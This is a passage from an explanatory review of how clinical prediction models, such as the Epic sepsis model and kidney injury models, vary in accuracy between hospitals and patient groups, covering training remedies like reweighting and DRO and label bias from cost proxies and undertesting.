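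The patients must therefore differ in more than how often they have sepsis, or the records must describe them differently. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that, within a single hospital, 95% of clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 38% in intensive care. In some departments, C-reactive protein, white cell count and creatinine, which doctors routinely use to identify sepsis, did not distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it. Statistical significance also depends on the number of patients, so differences in department size may explain part of the contrast.

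### Differences between patient groups

Wong and colleagues also compared groups defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity within each system. Sepsis was more common in older, male, White and non-Hispanic patients. Performance was closely associated with each group's sepsis rate, and the researchers saw no sign that these characteristics had a separate effect. Two Boston-area studies of version 2 show the direction and size of such an association.

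*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covers 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital group that had trained the model on its own records. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine's three hospitals, which used the model without local adjustment. Clinicians did not see the scores in either study, so alerts could not affect treatment.

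| Group | Sepsis rate, Mass General Brigham | AUROC, Mass General Brigham | Sepsis rate, Tufts | AUROC, Tufts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.1% | 0.92 | 1.9% | 0.89 |
| Asian | 3.0% | 0.91 | 2.9% | 0.85 |
| White | 3.3% | 0.88 | 3.9% | 0.84 |
| Women | 2.4% | 0.90 | 2.9% | 0.86 |
| Men | 3.6% | 0.88 | 3.8% | 0.86 |

The AUROC is slightly lower in groups with more sepsis, but the differences by race and sex are at most 0.05. Differences by age and urgency are much larger. At Tufts, the AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34, who had a sepsis rate of 0.7%, and 0.75 for patients over 69, who had a rate of 7.0%. At Mass General Brigham, it was 0.95 for patients whom triage nurses rated "less urgent" and 0.74 for those who needed immediate care.

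Dutta and colleagues describe AUROC as independent of the sepsis rate and attribute its decline in sicker groups to "risk compression". They mean that nearly all these patients are at high risk, so they are hard to rank. If the scores were well calibrated, the formula that links AUROC to the spread of risk would imply that two randomly chosen patients in immediate need differ in risk by about 14 percentage points, compared with 3 points for two patients in the "urgent" category. The difference is larger in the sicker group but smaller as a proportion of the sepsis rate, which is 18% in that group.

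The sepsis rate matters less to a model's AUROC when hospitals treat similar kinds of patients. At Mass General Brigham, the model's AUROC was 0.88 at the two academic hospitals, where the sepsis rate was 3.9%, and 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.92) at the two smallest hospitals, where the rate was 0.9%.

Comparing AUROCs can also miss differences that matter to patients. At the threshold of 25 that Epic suggested for a first evaluation, sensitivity at Tufts was 67% for patients over 69 but 35% for those under 34, the age group with the highest AUROC. The model missed 35 of the 54 patients under 34 with sepsis. The audit in the four health systems covered each group's sepsis rate, median score and AUROC, which are not enough to detect such a difference.

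### Possible causes of the differences between systems

Wong and colleagues suggest that the model detects sepsis better when it begins before the patient reaches hospital. Sepsis that develops on a ward affects people who are already ill for another reason, so its signs are less distinctive. More than half of the sepsis cases at MetroHealth and Emory began in the emergency department, compared with fewer than half in Oregon and Michigan.

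The figures from Mass General Brigham support this explanation. The AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. All three settings used the same model, record system and definition of sepsis, so these cannot account for the decline.

Short visits by low-risk patients probably also contribute. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of patients went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.75. The overall AUROC of 0.89 includes many easy comparisons between these two groups. The median stay at MetroHealth and Emory was about five hours, so their results probably include many such comparisons too.

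Severity of illness is a weaker explanation. Oregon and Michigan contributed only large referral centres, where patients tend to have more complex illnesses, but 1.6% of all patients in Oregon died in hospital, compared with 0.6% in Michigan and 0.7% at Emory. Michigan also had the lowest death rate among patients with sepsis, 7%, yet the lowest AUROC. Death rates are only a rough measure of severity, but if severity were the main cause, Oregon should have had the lowest AUROC.

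Longer stays create more opportunities for false alerts. The median patient had 11 predictions at MetroHealth, covering about three hours, and 93 in Michigan, covering almost a day. Suppose a patient without sepsis has a 2% chance of a false alert in every three-hour period. After three hours, 2% of these patients have had a false alert, and after 24 hours, about 15% have. Specificity per patient falls from 98% to 85%, although the model is equally accurate in every period.

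Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. The share of cases excluded does not match the ranking of the four systems by AUROC. Michigan had the largest share excluded (30%), but MetroHealth had the second largest (20%) and the highest AUROC. The exclusions matter more for how many cases a hospital can expect to catch, because a sensitivity of 60% among the remaining cases means that the alerts identified only 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

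Other differences are harder to assess. The Michigan data run from November to March and the Emory data cover only August and September, so seasonal illnesses could affect the comparison. The outcome also depends on when doctors order cultures and antibiotics, which may vary between systems. With four systems and this many differences, no statistical analysis of the published totals could isolate one cause.

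### Evaluating patients or individual predictions

Most of the results above come from patient-level or encounter-level evaluation, which counts each hospital stay once. Tuttle and colleagues compared this method with prediction-level evaluation, which tests the scores as clinicians would see them during a stay.

The patient-level analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay for patients without sepsis. The AUROC was 0.86. The prediction-level analysis used each patient's highest score over the previous two hours, updated every hour, and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62. The number of false alerts for each correct one rose from 6 to 24.

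Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level method is biased in the model's favour. It ignores false alerts that occur more than eight hours before sepsis begins. Patients without sepsis also had little time to trigger a false alert, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for some hours, so an early false alert can suppress a later, correct one. When the researchers simulated this silencing, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

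Prediction-level AUROCs in the four health systems were higher, at 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. Part of the difference may be due to fine-tuning, which the Tufts model lacked. The Tufts analysis also compared patients at the same hour of their stay. Most cases of sepsis begin soon after arrival, when scores are also highest, so when an analysis mixes early and late predictions, its AUROC partly reflects this general pattern.

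Prediction-level evaluation did not remove the differences between the four systems. For sepsis within four hours, the AUROC was still 0.11 lower in Michigan than at MetroHealth, so the number of predictions per patient cannot be the only cause. The choice of method can also change how the hospitals rank. When the researchers counted sepsis at any later point in the stay, the AUROC was 0.76 at Emory and 0.79 in Oregon, whereas Emory had ranked above Oregon at the encounter level.

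### Moving a kidney injury model to other hospitals

In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained a model on 153,821 hospital stays in one US health system and tested it in five others without any local adjustment. For predicting moderate or severe kidney injury within 48 hours, the AUROC was 0.81 in the original system and between 0.68 and 0.80 in the others.

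Refitting the model to each system's own records raised the AUROC for any kidney injury from 0.71 to 0.83 at one site. The patients were the same, so the original AUROC was lower because the model fit them or their records poorly, not because they were harder to rank.

Some of the mismatch came from drug codes. The second most important input was a code for injectable vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. The other five systems used different codes for the drug, so this input was empty for all their patients. Other inputs were related to the outcome differently across systems. Haemoglobin, for example, was linked to higher risk in one system and lower risk in another, possibly because one of them recorded systematically higher values among patients with serious kidney injury.

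Hospitals can also differ widely in how often they order tests. In data used to predict when intensive-care patients would need drugs to raise their blood pressure, 66% of patients at a Boston hospital had a lactate test within the first day, compared with 11% in Memphis. Models that relied only on which tests staff had recently ordered generally did worst when moved to another hospital.

Song and colleagues proposed estimating the loss of accuracy in advance from differences in the distribution of the inputs. With the 13 most important inputs, their measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the fall in AUROC. They chose 13 because it gave the strongest correlation, and there were only five target systems, so 0.95 is probably too high. In further tests with other models and training sites, the correlation was above 0.9 for 16 of 18 models. The measure predicts a model's average loss at a new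 site, but not which patients it affects. The share of Black patients ranged from 0.4% to 21% across the six systems, but the researchers did not report how the gaps between racial groups varied between systems.

### Group gaps that change between hospitals

A study of deaths in intensive care used records from 2014 and 2015 from a database of 208 US hospitals, 179 of which remained after exclusions. Researchers trained a separate model at each of the ten hospitals with the most stays and tested it at the other nine. The median AUROC was 0.80, and half of the results were between 0.78 and 0.83.

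The study combined Black, Hispanic and Asian patients into one group and compared the models' sensitivity for that group with their sensitivity for all other patients. The median gap was 9 percentage points, and half of the gaps were between 5 and 17 points. Some models missed more deaths in the combined group, and others missed more among the remaining patients. A hospital's AUROC and calibration did not indicate how large its gap was.

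Chance probably explains much of this variation. Each test used 1,631 stays. If a fifth of the patients belonged to the minority group and 7% of patients died, a test would include only about 23 deaths in the minority group. Even if the true sensitivity were 75% for everyone, the measured gap would typically be about 7 points. When the researchers grouped the hospitals into four regions and used 5,000 stays for each test, the median gap fell to 4 points, which is also about what chance would produce.

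The researchers also used a different threshold at each test hospital, set at that hospital's death rate. A hospital therefore cannot assume that its own patients will show the same gap, in either direction, as the one measured elsewhere, but these results are weak evidence that the true gaps differ between hospitals.

### How much patient composition can explain

When every hospital uses the same coefficients, as with version 1 of the Epic model, differences in accuracy can come from the patients, their care or their records, but not from the model. Once each hospital has fine-tuned its own version, differences between the versions are another possible cause.

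Published results by patient group give a rough estimate of how a different patient mix would affect a model's performance. In the Tufts data, specificity was 99% for patients under 34, 91% for those aged 34 to 69 and 68% for those over 69. People over 69 made up 23% of the patients without sepsis. If another hospital had twice that share and specificity within each age group stayed the same, overall specificity would fall from 88% to 82%.

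At the Tufts rates, differences in age would probably account for no more than about three points of the 13-point gap in specificity between MetroHealth and Michigan. A quarter of the patients without sepsis were over 63 at MetroHealth and over 68 in Michigan, so the shares over 69 probably differ by less than ten points. The share of patients who go home from the emergency department may matter more than age.

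Hospital averages can be misleading about differences between patient groups. The AUROC was higher in the systems with more Black patients, who made up 66% of visits at Emory and 43% at MetroHealth but 15% in Michigan and 5% in Oregon. The systems with higher AUROCs also had shorter stays and more sepsis that began in the emergency department, so this pattern does not show that race affects the model's accuracy. Comparing racial groups within each system, as Wong and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

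A more direct test would compare the same kind of patient in different hospitals. If the AUROC for emergency patients were equal in all four systems, and likewise for ward and intensive-care patients, the overall differences would come from the mix of settings, which is a form of subpopulation shift. If emergency patients in Michigan still had a lower AUROC than those at MetroHealth, the cause would have to be something else, such as different illnesses within that setting, different records or poorer fine-tuning. The four systems did not share patient data, so they could not pool records for the weighted comparisons described earlier, but each could still run the same analysis by setting and share the results.

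## Experiments that change the training data or the training method

When hospitals differ in patients, records and care at once, comparing them leaves several possible explanations for a gap in accuracy. Researchers can narrow these down by changing the training data or the training method and measuring the gap again on the same test patients.

### Bias, variance and noise

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split each group's prediction error into bias, variance and noise. If the same type of model were trained many times, each time on a new random sample of patients, bias would be the error of the models' typical prediction compared with the best possible prediction. Variance would be the scatter of the individual models' predictions around the typical one. Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction, because patients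 with identical records can have different outcomes.

If N, B and V are the average noise, bias and variance in groups 0 and 1, then

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

This decomposition applies directly to squared errors such as the Brier score. For the error rate of yes-or-no predictions, the noise and variance terms are multiplied by extra weights. For example, where the typical prediction is wrong, variation between models reduces the error because some of them get the answer right by chance.

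| Part that differs between groups | Usual reason | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The model is too simple to fit both groups | A more flexible model |
| Variance | The group has few training patients or very varied ones | More patients from that group |
| Noise | The recorded inputs predict the outcome less well in that group | More or better variables |

Groups C and D from the section on patient characteristics illustrate the difference between the last two remedies. Both have a base rate of 30%, but C's patients have risks of 10% and 50%, and D's have risks of 25% and 35%. Exactly correct predictions have a Brier score of 0.170 in C and 0.208 in D, which is the noise in each group. Suppose a model estimates each risk from the outcomes of similar training patients, and has plenty of data for C but not for D.

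| Training patients from D | Variance in D | Expected Brier score in D | Gap to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.021 | 0.228 | 0.058 |
| 200 | 0.002 | 0.210 | 0.040 |
| 2,000 | 0.000 | 0.208 | 0.038 |

The first 180 extra patients remove about a third of the gap, and the next 1,800 remove almost none of it. If patients in group D appear to have similar risks only because staff often record the deciding risk factor wrongly, more accurate records would close the rest of the gap. If their risks really are that similar, no model can close the gap without doing worse than the best possible model in at least one group. Chen and colleagues prove this for any two groups with different levels of noise.

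Variance is the easiest part to estimate, because researchers can retrain the model on resampled data. Noise is hard to estimate when there are many inputs. Chen and colleagues therefore train on samples of increasing size n and fit a curve to each group's error:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as the data grow, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. In an example with census data, a model predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000. The difference between men and women in the share of high earners the model missed fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The curve predicts that this difference would settle at about 4 percentage points with unlimited data. It also predicts that the difference in false positive rates would stay at about 8 points, its level with the full data.

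### Intensive-care notes

The same researchers used logistic regression to predict hospital deaths from the words in the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston, with an AUROC of 0.81. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they were only 3.4% of the data and White patients were 71%. Black and Hispanic patients had similar death rates (10.9% and 10.3%) but very different error rates, so neither group size nor base rate explains the pattern.

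More training data reduced the error in every group and narrowed the gaps between some pairs of groups. Chen and colleagues then sorted the notes into 50 topics and compared the groups' error rates within each topic to find out where new variables might help. The error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across the ethnic groups among cancer patients, and from 5% to 20% among cardiac patients.

These ranges probably overstate the true differences. The data included only about 570 Asian and 880 Hispanic patients, of whom a fifth were in each test set, and few of those would have had notes about cancer. The two topics were also chosen for their large differences. Chen and colleagues did not collect any new variables, so they identified where new variables might help but did not test whether they do.

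### A kidney injury model trained on veterans

In 2019, Google's AI company DeepMind published a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. DeepMind trained it on the records of 703,782 US veterans, about 94% of them men. The model had an AUROC of 0.92 and detected 56% of episodes in men but 45% in women. The obvious explanation was that the data contained too few women.

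A University of Michigan team tested this explanation in a 2022 paper. *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (Cao, 2024) gives the full methods. DeepMind had not released its model, so the team built a similar one from 278,813 hospital stays at 118 veterans' hospitals. Because the veterans' computing system lacked the processors needed for DeepMind's neural network, they used boosted decision trees, the same type of model as version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model. The team's model has 1,467 inputs, including sex, and updates its predictions every six hours.

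The rebuilt model was less accurate than DeepMind's comparable tree model, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.89 for any kidney injury. The team then tested it on Michigan patients, about half of them women. Next, they set aside a fifth of the 165,359 Michigan stays to train ten more trees, which they added to the original 160. The table shows AUROCs for any kidney injury and for stage 3 or worse. An injury is stage 3 or worse if creatinine, a waste product in the blood, rises to more than three times its usual level or to at least 4.0 mg/dL, or if the patient needs dialysis.

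| Model and test patients | Any injury, women | Any injury, men | Stage 3 or worse, women | Stage 3 or worse, men | Gap at stage 3 or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 trees, veterans | 0.794 | 0.819 | 0.711 | 0.839 | 0.13 |
| 160 trees, Michigan | 0.848 | 0.844 | 0.763 | 0.827 | 0.06 |
| 170 trees, Michigan | 0.854 | 0.849 | 0.855 | 0.886 | 0.03 |
| 170 trees, veterans | 0.789 | 0.818 | 0.691 | 0.828 | 0.14 |

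The original model ranked patients by risk less accurately among women than among men in both health systems, but at Michigan only for the more severe stages of injury. For injury of any stage, the AUROC at Michigan was the same for both sexes. *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*, a 2026 review, says more broadly that models trained on the veterans' data underperformed in women.

The ten extra trees halved the gap between men and women at Michigan, but the extra women may not be the reason, because the new data also came from a different hospital. AUROC for stage 3 or worse rose by 0.09 for women and 0.06 for men. For stage 2 or worse, it rose from 0.66 to 0.82 across all Michigan patients. Much of the improvement therefore came from fitting the model to Michigan's patients and records. Training the extra trees only on Michigan men would show how much the women's data added.

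Among veterans, the gap did not close. The change from 0.13 to 0.14 is too small to interpret, although University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* emphasises that the gap grew. Only 94 women in the veteran cohort reached stage 3, so the test set, a fifth of the cohort, had about 19 of them. The published 95% interval for women's AUROC, 0.65 to 0.77, treats every six-hour prediction as independent, although the 88 positive ones came from those few women. If each woman counted once, the interval would be about 0.58 to 0.84, which includes the men's figure. The true interval is somewhere between the two.

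The gap at Michigan before the update is much better established, because about 720 test stays there involved a woman who reached stage 3. The veterans' training data also had few severe cases in women. It included 10,083 women, but only about 60 of them would have reached stage 3, compared with almost 1,400 men, so this shortage could still contribute to the gap.

### What matching the women showed

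The team then asked whether women treated at veterans' hospitals are simply harder to rank than women treated at Michigan. The women at veterans' hospitals were older on average (58 against 55), less often White (59% against 81%) and less likely to have heart failure on record (7% against 23%). For security reasons, the researchers could not combine the two sets of records, so they resampled the Michigan women to match the women at veterans' hospitals on average age and on the shares who were White, had chronic kidney disease or had heart failure.

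These four characteristics do not appear to explain the low AUROC among veterans. For stage 3 or worse, the 170-tree model had an AUROC of 0.856 among the matched Michigan women, almost the same as among all Michigan women (0.855) and far above the 0.691 among women at veterans' hospitals.

Cao concludes that differences in how the veterans' hospitals treat women are a more likely cause than differences between the patients. However, the experiment rules out only the four matched characteristics, and the researchers did not measure care. They also took diagnoses from the year before admission for veterans but from the current stay for Michigan patients, so "heart failure" may not describe the same patients in both systems.

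DeepMind's own model was not in widespread use when the Michigan paper appeared. According to Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*, the Department of Veterans Affairs said it was still studying various approaches.

### Cutting the largest group

Another way to balance the training data is to remove patients from the largest group. Ma, Horvath and colleagues (2025) tried this at a birth centre in North Carolina in *Building a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Depression*. Their random forest model uses health records to predict depression in the year after delivery. They trained it on 80% of 8,994 deliveries and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 50 random splits.

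The average AUROC was 0.726 for White women and 0.713 for Hispanic women. When the researchers reduced the number of White women in the data, performance for Hispanic women did not improve. Removing White women adds no information about Hispanic women, so it cannot reduce the variance of their predictions or the noise in their outcomes. It would help only by reducing bias, if the model had fitted the pattern in White women at the expense of a different one in Hispanic women. The result is consistent with no such bias.

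But there may have been no gap to remove, since the difference of 0.013 was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The data included 196 Hispanic women with postpartum depression, about 39 in each test set, so the AUROC from a single test set is uncertain by about ±0.10. A separate model, which the researchers trained on a national survey of 41,948 women, gives stronger evidence of a gap. Its AUROC was 0.735 for White women and 0.699 for Hispanic women. The researchers suspect that doctors detect and record depression less often in Hispanic women, which changing the mix of training patients would not fix.

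Ma and colleagues also tested whether more variables would help. Adding income and other statistics for each woman's neighbourhood left the AUROC essentially unchanged (0.714 without them, 0.707 with them). In the national survey, which recorded each woman's own family income, adding it to a reduced set of inputs raised the AUROC from 0.673 to 0.682. This suggests that area averages are a poor substitute for information about the patient. However, the gain is small and was measured across all women, so it does not show that adding family income would narrow the gap between groups.

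### Four ways to change the training method

Developers can also keep the same patients and change how much each one influences the model.

- **Reweighting** multiplies each patient's error by a weight. If a group makes up 10% of the training data, a weight of 5 for its patients and 0.56 for everyone else gives the two groups equal influence.
- **Group-balanced sampling** has a similar effect. The developers draw equal numbers from each group at every step of training, so they use patients from small groups repeatedly.
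- **Separate models** use only each group's own patients.
- **Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO)** minimises the error of the group for which the model does worst, instead of the average error.

In a common version of DRO, each group g has a weight q_g. After each training step, the algorithm multiplies q_g by exp(η × L_g), where L_g is the group's current error and η sets how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to add up to one. The next step concentrates on the groups with the largest weights. If two groups have equal weights and errors of 0.3 and 0.5, and η is 1, the new weights are 0.45 and 0.55.

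The earlier example of two groups with identical records but risks of 10% and 20% shows how the methods differ. Suppose 90% of the training patients belong to the lower-risk group and group membership is not an input to the model.

| Training method | Prediction, true risk 10% | Prediction, true risk 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11% | 11% |
| Reweighting or balanced sampling | 15% | 15% |
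| DRO | 20% | 20% |
| Separate models | 10% | 20% |

When a model gives the same prediction to a group with a 10% risk and a group with a 20% risk, DRO sets that prediction at 20%, double the lower-risk group's actual risk. At any prediction below 50%, the higher-risk group has the larger average error, so DRO reduces only that group's error. One correction subtracts from each group's error the part that its base rate makes unavoidable, which lowers the prediction to about 15%.

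Separate models are the only method in the table that gets both groups right, but each has less data and therefore more variance. In preliminary tests by Chen and colleagues, separate models increased the error in both groups. With enough data, a shared model that receives group membership could also predict 10% and 20%, with or without reweighting. Changing the weights has much less effect on such a model because it can make a different prediction for each group.

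### Testing the methods on hospital records

In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared these methods with ordinary training. They used records of 212,140 Stanford patients to predict death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days and readmission within 30 days. They also predicted deaths in two intensive-care databases, with 21,139 and 30,680 patients. For each of the five tasks, they defined groups by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity.

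The researchers tested separate models for each patient group, balanced sampling and five versions of distributionally robust optimization (DRO). They also tried selecting the final model by its performance in the worst group instead of its average performance. Most of the models were neural networks. The researchers calculated bootstrap intervals for the difference in performance between each method and ordinary training.

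With few exceptions, no method did better than ordinary training on all patients. No method improved the readmission model, and in the intensive-care data ordinary training was best overall and for every group. In predicting deaths at Stanford, selecting the model by its worst group's AUROC raised the overall AUROC by about 0.007 but not the worst group's, and it made calibration worse.

The exceptions mostly concerned calibration. The model's average calibration error was 0.65 percentage points for Black patients, and balanced sampling reduced it by 0.35 points (95% interval 0.05 to 0.89). For patients aged 18 to 29, the error was 0.63 points, and separate training reduced it by about 0.30 points. Only 0.69% of patients in that age group died, so the original error was almost as large as their risk of death.

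The DRO results by age fit the example above. The death rate was 4.1% among patients aged 75 to 89 and below 0.7% among those under 45. DRO slightly improved calibration for the oldest group but made predictions worse for younger patients. The version of DRO that adjusts for each group's base rate worsened performance the least.

Two features of the study help explain why ordinary training was hard to beat. The Stanford models received age, sex, race and ethnicity as inputs and were flexible enough to learn a different risk for each group, so bias was probably small. The training dataset was also large. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that other training methods might help more with lower-capacity models, smaller datasets or more extreme imbalance. The TabPFN simulation in the first section has both a smaller dataset and more extreme imbalance.

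The results are also less conclusive for small groups. The Stanford data included 8,189 Black patients, 2% of whom died, so the test set contained only about 41 deaths in this group. The AUROC of the ordinarily trained model had an interval of 0.77 to 0.87 for these patients, so a modest improvement would have been hard to detect.

Pfohl and colleagues conclude that developers who want better predictions for a particular group may need more patients from it or variables that reduce the noise. The retraining by Subbaswamy and colleagues, described earlier, gives some support to adding patients, but they did not compare this with giving more weight to the existing ones.

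### The 2023 benchmark

Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets in the benchmark that defined the four basic types of subpopulation shift. They trained more than 10,000 models. Four of the datasets were medical, three of chest X-rays and one of clinical notes.

Specialised methods improved accuracy in the worst group when the problem was a spurious correlation or class imbalance. They helped little with attribute imbalance, where some groups are rare in the training data, or attribute generalisation, where some groups are absent. This agrees with the variance explanation, since giving a rare group more weight does not add patients, and a group with no patients in the training data cannot be reweighted. The pattern also helps explain why the benchmark and the Stanford results differ. A hospital model that uses age and earlier diagnoses may have few inputs that are spuriously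 correlated with the outcome, as the scanner was in the hip-fracture example, so methods that remove such correlations would help less.

The benchmark also showed that results depend a lot on how the final model is chosen. Most methods need group labels in the data used to choose it. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst outcome class worked surprisingly well and needed no group labels.

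However, better worst-group accuracy can mean worse results on other measures, including PPV. For example, only 0.21% of the Swedish heart-attack patients in the first section had a cardiac arrest. If developers gave patients with and without an arrest equal total weight, the model would give a patient at average risk a prediction of 50%. At a threshold of 50%, it would detect many more of the arrests, but nearly all its alerts would be false. Hospitals would need to apply the log-odds correction before reading such a score as a risk.

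These results are for methods available up to 2023. The postpartum depression study is one of the few later tests on health records covered here, and it tested one remedy at one hospital. Its result is consistent with the Stanford study's but adds little evidence, because it included so few Hispanic women with depression.

### Levelling down

A gap can also close because the model gets worse for the group it served better, which researchers call levelling down. In the first section's sepsis example, the model detects 68 of 80 men with sepsis (85%) and 12 of 20 women (60%). A hospital could equalise sensitivity by withholding 20 of the correct alerts for men at random. Sensitivity would then be 60% for both groups, but the hospital would miss 20 more men with sepsis and detect no more women.

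Some published correction methods randomise predictions, which Chen and colleagues consider ethically unjustifiable for clinical tasks such as scoring the severity of illness.

Training can also narrow the gap between groups by making predictions worse for all of them, in ways that are less visible. In groups C and D, exactly correct risk predictions had Brier scores of 0.170 and 0.208. A model that predicted 30% for everyone would score 0.210 in both groups. An auditor who looked only at the gap would prefer this model, although it is worse for both groups and cannot rank patients by risk. Pfohl and colleagues warn that penalising differences between groups during training often reduces the fit for every group, including the one it was meant to help.

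Comparing each group's results before and after the change can reveal a loss of accuracy that a narrower gap hides. The ten extra trees at Michigan raised the AUROC for kidney injury of stage 3 or worse in both sexes, and raised it more for women, which narrowed the gap. For kidney injury that required dialysis, however, the same update lowered the AUROC from 0.956 to 0.940 for women and from 0.955 to 0.930 for men.

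## Studies that test whether the recorded outcome is right

The group comparisons in the previous sections treat the recorded outcome as correct. But a hospital records sepsis only if someone suspects it, and kidney disease only if someone orders a test. Label bias occurs when the error in the recorded outcome differs between groups. Developers and auditors usually use the same records, so the same error affects both the model and its evaluation.

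### How a biased record passes an audit

Suppose groups E and F each have 1,000 patients, similar characteristics and 100 true cases of a disease. Doctors record all the cases in E but only 60 in F. Developers train a group-aware and a group-blind model on equal numbers of patients from each group. The table compares the true observed-to-expected ratio with the one an auditor would calculate from the records. A ratio above 1 means the model underestimates risk.

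| | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| True base rate | 10% | 10% |
| Recorded base rate | 10% | 6% |
| Group-aware model, average prediction | 10% | 6% |
| Apparent ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True ratio | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Group-blind model, average prediction | 8% | 8% |
| Apparent ratio | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| True ratio | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The group-aware model looks perfectly calibrated against the recorded outcomes, but it predicts 60 cases in F where there are 100. The group-blind model appears to overestimate risk in F but underestimates it. If a hospital recalibrated the group-blind model for each group using the recorded outcomes, F's average prediction would fall from 8% to 6%, further from the true rate of 10%.

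Error rates can mislead in the same way. Suppose an alert flags 80% of true cases and 10% of other patients in both groups, and doctors miss cases in F at random. The true PPV is 47% in both groups. In F, only 48 of the 80 correct alerts match a recorded case, so the PPV appears to be 28%. Sensitivity still appears to be 80%, but only because doctors miss cases at random. If doctors and the model both tend to miss mild cases, sensitivity will look too high.

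*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive medical images as negative. They trained models on the altered and the original labels, then tested them all on the original labels. The more easily a model could tell the groups apart, the more accuracy the mislabelled group lost. When the two groups' images looked alike, the model mostly avoided this loss because it learned the correct pattern from the other group.

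Including group membership as an input can make a model worse when the recorded outcome is biased, although it improves calibration when the outcome is right. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that used race and ethnicity as inputs and was trained on an incomplete proxy for a disease. Compared with a fuller standard (a blood test or a doctor's diagnosis), the model underestimated risk in every group, most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

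### Health cost as a stand-in for need

In the best-known case of label bias, the label was recorded accurately but measured the wrong quantity. US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments, and the industry estimates that these algorithms score roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of them at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

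The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs, on the assumption that patients who need more care cost more. The researchers compared the costs and health of patients with similar scores.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Annual cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
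| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

An audit of costs alone would have found the scores well calibrated for both Black and White patients. But at the threshold for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Across the range of scores, they also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more severe kidney failure. Their care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of conditions. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, including transport, work, childcare, distrust and the way doctors treat Black patients.

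Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a programme without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. Black patients' share of the group above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure is an upper benchmark for a better model, not a forecast, because the simulation used each patient's actual health, which a model can only predict.

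Retraining gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The model that predicted cost was better at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the model that predicted flare-ups.

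Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, and the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random from those with the same scores.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of health, because it includes only diagnosed conditions. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9), so the records may undercount their illnesses and the true gap in health may be larger. Obermeyer returned to the subject in KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (June 2026), which covers how far the health care industry has come since the study.

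### Patients whom nobody tested

Many models take their outcome from laboratory results and treat untested patients as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, call differences in testing rates between groups "disparate censorship". If doctors test one of two equally sick groups less often, more of its sick patients are mislabeled as healthy.

*Racial differences in laboratory testing* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared the testing of Black and White patients in emergency departments in Boston and Ann Arbor. The study matched visits by Black patients with visits by White patients of the same age and sex who had the same main complaint and triage score. The table shows the results for the 94,320 matched visits in Boston. The results in Ann Arbor were similar.

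| Test | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin | 17.2% | 19.3% |

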